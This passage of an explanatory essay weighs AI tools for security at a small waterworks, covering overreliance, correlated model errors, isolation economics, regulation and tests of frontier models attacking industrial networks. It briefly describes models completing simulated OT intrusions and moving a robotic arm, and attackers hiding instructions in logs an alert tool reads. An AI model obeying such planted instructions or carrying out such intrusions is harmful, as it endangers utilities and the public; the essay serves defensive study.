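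However, analysts may check a tool's output less as they get used to it. In a case study in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts at first verified by hand every suggestion from an assistant called CyberAlly, and later left routine tasks to it. This is sensible if the tool has proved reliable on the cases that matter. But at a waterworks with one attack a year, months of correctly closed false alarms provide almost no evidence of how the tool would handle the attack.

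### Changing what the reviewer sees

Researchers measure overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses this measure in an experiment in which participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding analyses written by a language model to the AI's predictions did not significantly change participants' accuracy or overreliance.

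Explanations can also do harm. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, they brought no overall benefit. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 compared with no explanation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, cites research that links stronger overreliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. At the waterworks, an alert tool should therefore give the search it ran, the log line it found and the number of the vendor's work order. An operator can check these in a minute, but can do little with three paragraphs of reasoning except agree with them.

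As a way to reduce overreliance, *Trusting the Tool* also lists asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The operator would look at the gateway's log, write down "vendor" or "intruder", and only then open the tool's verdict. But *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes a tool for investigating intrusion alerts, warns that delaying the advice can make experienced analysts ignore it when it is right. In its user study, analysts instead saw evidence for and against each type of intrusion, without a recommendation.

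Showing how confident the AI is seems to help too. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants used an AI's advice first without an aid and then with one. When they could see the AI's confidence, they followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Reflective questions prompted more critical thinking about the advice, but participants still tended to follow it when it was wrong. A confidence display is only as reliable as its figures, and some recent agents' figures do not distinguish their successes from their failures.

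### Planted errors and lost practice

A utility can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting errors in the material they check. Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts hardly helps, because nearly all of them were false alarms and a sample of several hundred may contain no attack. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, both to keep screeners alert and to measure how many weapons they miss.

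At the waterworks, a supervisor could take copies of old alerts, add signs of a real intrusion, attach a fluent verdict of "harmless" and mix them into the queue. If the staff caught all 29 planted errors, the supervisor could be 95 per cent confident that their true miss rate was no more than 10 per cent. If they missed two out of 20, the observed miss rate would be 10 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent at the same confidence level. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, and the supervisor has to tell the operator about each one before anyone acts on it.

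People also need practice to notice that an answer is wrong. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may lose manual skills and overlook safety-related information that the AI has missed. It does not measure how quickly skills fade, but there is reason to expect a loss, because staff would have fewer alerts to practise on. With the error rates of the AIDA system described earlier, they would investigate about 62 false alarms a year instead of 5,256. That would greatly reduce their workload, but someone who handles about one alert a week will have little sense of what ordinary vendor maintenance looks like in the logs.

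Staff at the waterworks could investigate one alert in 50 without help before seeing the tool's verdict, which would come to about 105 alerts a year, or roughly two a week. They could also practise running the pumps by hand on a quiet day when the water tower is full.

### Why a second check is worth less than it seems

If one reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors, two reviewers might seem to miss only 1 per cent. That is true only if they miss different errors. When the second reviewer has read the first one's approval, or learned the job from the same colleague, they will often miss the same ones. SPAR-H has a formula for a second error that depends strongly on the first, where P is the usual error probability:

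chance of the second error, given the first = (1 + P) ÷ 2

For P = 0.1 this is 0.55. The two reviewers together would then miss 5.5 per cent of errors instead of 1 per cent.

Engineers deal with the same problem in hardware. Suppose the waterworks fits two relays in its chlorine trip, either of which can cut the power to the dosing pump. With the sticking rate and yearly test used earlier, each is stuck 0.2 per cent of the time on average. If they stick independently, both are stuck about 0.0005 per cent of the time. But damp in the cabinet, or a bad batch from the factory, might make both stick at once. This is a common-cause failure, and the beta factor is the share of a component's failures that have such a shared cause. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, shared causes add

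0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001

or 0.01 per cent, nearly 20 times the figure for independent failures. Fitting a third identical relay would not reduce this part at all. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating the beta factor, which gives credit for separate cables and different designs, among other things.

If two language models are each wrong in 5 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong in 2.5 per cent, ten times as many. The table shows the results over 10,000 cases for a utility that accepts every answer on which the models agree, assuming that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer.

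| | Errors independent | Half of the errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,250 |
| Models disagree | 950 | 500 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 250 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The models that share errors agree in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for those that do not. A vendor could present the higher agreement as evidence of reliability, even though it partly reflects that the second model is a less useful check.

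### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The earlier idea of letting separately written versions of a program vote works well only if the versions fail independently. In the best-known test of this, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

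Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced only about 127. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Two programs, one from each university, failed 2,297 and 936 times. By chance they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, several students checked for only one of the two possible angles, zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a lack of understanding of geometry, not to the specification. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

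Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions are less reliable together than the independence calculation predicts, but not that they are useless. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and the result might differ for other problems. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification.

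### How often language models share their errors

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They agreed more often if they came from the same developer or had the same architecture, so buying the second model from another company should help somewhat. However, more accurate models also tended to agree more often on wrong answers.

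*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though for 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

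The 87 per cent covers only questions on which the models have already failed together. It doesn't measure how often that happens, so it is not a beta factor. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, using 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. It might be lower for questions about a firmware version or a log entry, which don't require predicting an event.

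A more direct test is to have one model review another's work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix. Three of Anthropic's models reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, and could run the code and write their own tests.

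| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even the best setting missed nearly half of the wrong patches. Across all nine settings, the reviewers wrongly rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9 per cent. The miss rates apply to hard cases, because the usual tests had already removed the obvious mistakes. They may also be too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original problem report may not have required what the stricter test checks. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review, but the poor result does not favour their product.

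*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often, or defend a wrong verdict more persuasively. A utility that adds a reviewing model should therefore test it on cases with known answers, counting how often it approves faulty output and how often it rejects correct output. The utility should also compare these results with those from running the first model's output through a compiler or a test.

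### Checks that do not read the text

People and language models can both miss an error because the text sounds right, but some checks do not depend on how the text sounds.

| Check | Error it can expose | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a PLC program | A variable that does not exist | A missing condition in an interlock |
| Replaying a crash | A reported memory error that is not there | A logic flaw that causes no crash |
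| Testing a water sample by hand | A false reading from the chlorine sensor | A wrong dose between two samples |
| Reading a pressure gauge below the tower | A false level on the screen | An intruder who has not yet touched the process |
| Calling someone at the pump house | A claim that the pump is running | Anything that person cannot see or hear |

Staff can check an AI summary against the gauge using only school physics. With little water flowing, each bar of pressure corresponds to about 10.2 metres of water above the gauge. Suppose the bottom of the tower's tank is 20 metres above the gauge and the tank is 6 metres deep. A reading of 2.5 bar means the water surface is 25.5 metres above the gauge, so the tank is about 92 per cent full. If an AI summary calls the tower nearly empty, someone should find out why the two disagree before starting the pump. CISA similarly recommends training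 staff to check AI output against other sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

These checks can also have common causes of error. An operator can't use a gauge to check for a faulty sensor if the gauge displays that same sensor's reading. A phone call is much less useful if the operator asks "The pump's off, isn't it?", because a tired colleague may just agree, whereas answering "What is the pump doing?" requires the colleague to go and look.

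If the model is again wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and a measurement or test exposes four in five of those errors, 1 per cent of cases are still wrong. A reviewer who misses half of the remaining errors leaves 0.5 per cent, the same as the careful reviewer described earlier, who missed only one in ten. However, the remaining errors may well be subtle, and the reviewer could miss more than half of them. It makes sense to run the mechanical checks first, so that the reviewer can spend the available time on claims that no instrument can test.

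## Deciding which jobs to give to AI

Utilities seldom have to decide about AI in general. A vendor offers a product that can read logs, close alerts and disconnect equipment, and the utility has to decide which of these permissions to switch on. It can ask six questions about each one:

1. What exactly is the job? "Help with security" is too vague to assess, while "close alerts about vendor logins at the remote-access gateway" is narrow enough.
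2. What is the worst wrong output? Silence during an attack counts as an output.
3. Who or what would notice the mistake? A gauge or a colleague counts only if it does not depend on the tool.
4. How soon would they notice, compared with how quickly the harm develops?
5. Can staff undo it, and do they have to drive to the site to do so?
6. What happens without the tool? If nobody reads the alerts now, even a mediocre tool may be an improvement.

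If a wrong output could defeat a safety function such as the chlorine trip, the tool needs the evidence that IEC 61508 requires. The table applies the questions to the five jobs at the waterworks.

| Job | Worst wrong output | Who or what notices, and when | Can staff undo it? | Without the tool | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | A patch that blinds the operator's screen | A trial on a spare controller, days before installation | Yes, by restoring the old version | Manufacturers find flaws more slowly | Allow on copies of the code; a person approves each patch |
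| Detecting intrusions | Silence during an attack | Perhaps nobody, until a pump stops | No, the intruder has gained time | Staff see only physical effects | Allow as an addition; keep every existing alarm |
| Investigating alerts | A real intrusion closed as vendor maintenance | Someone who rechecks closed alerts, days later or never | Only by reopening the alert, after a delay | Most alerts go unread | Allow it to gather evidence; close an alert only on evidence the intruder could not have written |
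| Acting on the system | The PLC isolated while the tower is nearly empty | A low-level alarm, within hours | Yes, but perhaps only on site | The operator acts after a half-hour drive | Allow short blocks of outside addresses; the operator decides on isolation |
| Writing programs and safety documents | A missing interlock condition or hazard | An independent test or reviewer, before start-up | Yes before start-up, not after an overdose | Engineers write more slowly | Allow drafts; someone else first lists the hazards and tests |

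Another plant may reach different decisions. If a control room has staff all night, an operator can approve an isolation within a minute, so there is little reason to automate the approval. The decisions also change if the utility uses the tool to cut spending on other defences. A detector that misses half of all intrusions is still useful alongside a contractor's monitoring, but replacing the contractor with it could leave the plant worse off.

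### When automatic isolation pays

Suppose the waterworks is considering an agent that isolates the PLC whenever it thinks it has found an intruder. All the costs and probabilities in this example are invented. Serious attacks occur 0.1 times a year. An attack disrupts the water supply with probability 0.5 without the agent and 0.2 with it, and a disruption costs 1,000 units. The agent's average saving is

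0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 1,000 = 30 units a year

Each false isolation costs 4 units for the call-out and follow-up checks, so 7.5 false isolations a year (30 ÷ 4) would cancel the saving.

That is a strict limit. Acting on all 5,256 false alarms from the detector described earlier would cost the agent's operator about 21,000 units a year. A filter with AIDA's published error rates would still leave about 62 false isolations, which would cost 248 units, more than eight times the saving.

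Having the tool phone the operator works better than automatic isolation. Suppose the operator can look at the log and isolate the PLC from home, but the delay means the chance of disruption falls only to 0.3. The saving is then 20 units a year, and 62 calls at 0.05 units each reduce it by about 3. The net gain is 17 units, compared with a net loss of 218 for automatic isolation. Automatic isolation would be better only if the agent made no more than about three false isolations a year.

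Assuming a flat cost of 4 units also leaves out the worst cases. If one false isolation in 50 happens when the tower is nearly empty and costs 200 units, the average cost rises to about 7.9 units. The limit then falls from 7.5 to 3.8 a year.

### How uncertain the attack rate is

The saving is proportional to the attack rate, which the utility has little basis for estimating. Suppose it chose 0.1 attacks a year because it had suffered one serious attack in ten years. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.0025 to 0.56 attacks a year.

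| Attacks a year | Basis | Saving a year | False isolations that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | The 30 or so Minnesota victims among 152,000 US water systems | 0.06 units | One in 67 years |
| 0.0025 | Lower end of the interval | 0.75 units | One in about 5 years |
| 0.1 | One attack in ten years | 30 units | 7.5 a year |
| 0.56 | Upper end of the interval | 168 units | 42 a year |

The same agent could therefore be a bargain or a waste of money, and the utility cannot tell which from its own records, because even ten years without an attack would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.3 attacks a year. The estimate in the first row is probably too low for a utility with a controller on the internet, because it leaves out victims in other states and treats every water system as equally exposed.

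Statistics on attacks across industry help only a little in estimating the rate of attacks on one waterworks. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a roundup by the security company Kaspersky of roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery. Calculating a rate from such a list would require knowing how many organisations were at risk and how many attacks never became public.

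The rate may also be rising. Kaspersky's researchers found that many attempts to attack industrial equipment were timid or clumsy, which Help Net Security attributes to the attackers' lack of engineering knowledge. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment plants, was meant to raise the chlorine dose, but its code for doing so only added text to a configuration file, and an error made the program delete itself before reaching that step. At an Israeli food producer, by contrast, an intruder held open the right refrigeration valves, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. If language models can supply the engineering knowledge that attackers lack, the future rate will be higher than past attacks suggest.

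Because of this uncertainty, it makes sense to start with measures that cause no false isolations. If taking the PLC off the internet prevents four attacks in five, it saves 0.08 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 40 units a year, more than the agent would. The agent could then save only 6 more units a year, which 1.5 false isolations a year would cancel.

### The nine-agency guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice on these decisions is the guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

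- understand AI, including its particular risks in OT, and train staff to judge its output;
- consider whether the plant needs AI for the purpose, and what data and access the vendor would get;
- establish governance, with clear responsibilities and tests away from the live plant;
- build in oversight and fail-safes.

The guidance is voluntary. Although several companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it, it advises operators to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they turn to AI. The NSA (2025) puts this more strongly in its summary, advising operators to integrate AI only when there are clear benefits that outweigh the risks.

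The guidance's firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate. "Safety" here means functional safety, so the statement applies to the chlorine trip but not to every security decision. The guidance lists autonomous defence of OT and IT among the uses found at the business levels of the network. But it tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them.

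CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the plant. If data must go to the business network, the guidance recommends one-way transfer through an audited holding area. The waterworks could send its tower levels and controller logs to an office server every minute over a link that carries nothing in the other direction. An intruder who took over the AI tool would gain no route to the PLC. The tool couldn't isolate the PLC either, so following this advice rules out automatic isolation inside the plant. The tool could still block an address at the remote-access gateway, which is on the office side.

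So that operators can fall back to conventional or manual operation, the guidance recommends adding the ways the AI could fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their safety procedures and incident response plans. The waterworks could record in its plan who switches off the alert tool if it starts closing every alert, and who reads the alerts that night. To address the break-even problem, the guidance also recommends that operators compare a tool's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

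### Binding rules and sector regulators

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems include those intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component and states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify.

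At a European waterworks, a model that monitors pressure to protect the mains could therefore be high-risk, while a similar model sold only to detect intruders would not be high-risk on this ground. An agent that isolates controllers might also be exempt, even though it could leave the town without water, so buyers should not take the exemption as a sign that a tool is harmless. A product that both detects intruders and adjusts the chlorine dose would probably not be exempt, because its purpose is not solely cybersecurity.

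The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Nuclear regulators have mostly issued principles so far. The American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It covers how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, which are close to the second and third questions in the procedure above.

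In June 2025, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved CIP-015-1, a mandatory standard for operators of the more important high-voltage grid systems. They must monitor traffic inside their protected networks, and detect and evaluate anomalies. An anomaly detector is one way to comply, but the standard does not require AI, and it does not apply to waterworks.

The US Department of Energy, which is not the grid's regulator, is more enthusiastic. In a speech on 18 November, Andrew McClure, head of the department's cybersecurity office, said that strain on the grid and security threats had led the department to turn increasingly to AI (MeriTalk, 2026). At the same event, a manager at Argonne National Laboratory said that a new AI model had done grid computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. That speed is useful for planning, but it is not evidence that AI can safely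 respond to an intruder.

The department also supports testing through a platform called Mjölnir. Utilities and vendors can upload a model to it and measure how easily an attacker could manipulate the model or extract data from it, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. This would help a utility compare how well two products resist attack, but the utility would still have to test both on its own alerts to learn how often they dismiss a real intrusion.

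### The case for speed

Supporters of faster adoption say that attackers now move too quickly for people to respond. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can let defenders detect attacks, respond and recover at machine speed, given enough coordination, but that they will not benefit automatically.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes how the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on an isolated copy of a factory network, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The testers gave the models only the boundaries of the network's segments. The models met all eight attack goals, and in the last test one took control of the arm and moved it. The models needed a person's approval before any physical action.

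In one run, a model got from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The waterworks' operator, half an hour away, would arrive too late, but might still act in time if they could approve an isolation by phone. The result therefore supports fast alerts and remote controls as much as automatic action. The attack relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, and changing the passwords would have removed one of those routes without any AI.

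Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls for machine-speed defence, which the company sells, and a binding "readiness clock" for critical infrastructure. The company says its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 per cent in testing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. A utility would also want to know how often those countermeasures interrupted legitimate traffic.

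Others doubt the urgency. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is a weaker argument against preparing, because utilities take months or years to change their defences.

### The case against, and advice without control

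In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) argues that security developers are adopting language models in conflict with good practice and legal obligations. Security work requires discipline and traceable decisions, which a model that infers likely answers from its training data does not reliably provide. In his view, symbolic AI, which follows explicitly programmed rules, avoids most of these weaknesses, though it also has trouble with traceability. He suggests surrounding language models with secondary systems, exceeding the legal minimum for security, and not using the models at all in some situations.

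He cites studies of GitHub's Copilot from 2022 and 2023 to show that language models can write only simple code, but current models are far better at programming. His point about traceability is less dated. If an alert tool closes a case, the waterworks can keep a record of the tool's searches and stated reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. His remedy also fits the evidence on plant commands, where a short program applying written rules did better than four language models. It is less suitable where nobody can write the rules in advance, as with an unfamiliar log format.

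A middle position is that AI should advise but not act. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a blog post for the consultancy Airbus Protect, wants an expert to make the final decision on whether to isolate part of a network or block an account. An AI tool may flag an administrator's login at 3 a.m. because it has no information about the maintenance planned for that night, and an attacker can hide instructions in the logs the tool reads.

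Jowers also warns that an intruder can drain the budget by generating masses of ambiguous events, each of which a paid model has to investigate. At AIDA's 11 cents per alert, 100,000 alerts in one night would cost the waterworks $11,000. A spending limit would cap the bill but leave the remaining alerts uninvestigated, perhaps including one from the real attack.

The case for a human decision is strong when the action is isolating a PLC, but weaker when it is an easily reversed 60-minute block on one outside address. If a waterworks has no expert on duty at night and only an expert may approve blocks, nothing is blocked until morning. Requiring an expert's approval also does little good if the expert approves whatever the tool recommends.

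### Three successes in ten

Jowers bases part of his case on the different success rates that attackers and defenders need. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. He argues that three cheap successes are excellent for an attacker, but that a 70 per cent failure rate would be catastrophic in defence. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives the older version of this argument, which is that defenders must patch everything because attackers need only one success.

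The figure comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The simulation is "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network mentioned earlier, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", the seven-step industrial attack. However, it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

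AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model did better a few weeks later. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The tests show that the model can complete an industrial attack, but they give only a rough idea of how often, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 7 and 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

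Both simulations made things easy for the attacker. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were active, and it paid no penalty for setting off alerts. Under those conditions an attacker can simply try again, and the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

On a defended network, a failed attempt may give the attacker away. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed one leads the defenders to shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

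s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Attacker's chance of eventual success, for s = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 32% |

The asymmetry can even favour the defender during an attack, because the intruder has to get through every step unnoticed, while the defender has to notice only one. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting someone, the intruder would complete them all unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time. A seven-step attack would go unnoticed 70 per cent of the time, so defenders are less likely to catch an intruder who takes a short route to the pumps.

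Layers of defence help less if one weakness gets an intruder through several of them. According to Help Net Security's account of Booz Allen's test, firewalls, separated network segments and endpoint tools slowed the models or flagged their activity, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found another way. One gateway had open, authenticated sessions to 14 industrial devices, so access to the gateway gave access to them all. Flagging an intruder is valuable when defenders respond by removing it, but the article describes no defenders trying to remove the models.

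The harm from a defensive tool that fails seven times in ten depends on how it fails. A detector that misses seven intrusions in ten still catches three that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, provided every other protection remains in place. But an agent that isolates the wrong controller does new harm each time. So a modest success rate may be acceptable for a detector whose alarms staff can handle, but not for an agent with control of the plant.

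The asymmetry argument is most convincing for a utility with no security staff. Its tools may flag an intruder, but nobody reads the alert, so d is close to zero and the attacker can keep trying. Such a utility seems to have the most to gain from an AI agent that acts alone, but it is also the least able to test one, notice its mistakes or repair the damage.

A small utility can get more from protections that work without anyone watching, such as taking the PLC off the internet, turning its key switch to Run and hard-wiring the chlorine trip. It could then add brief automatic blocks at the gateway. If it needs more than that, it could share a monitoring service, staffed at night, with other small utilities. The service should have no standing access to their controllers, because an intruder who broke into it could otherwise reach every utility's controllers at once.
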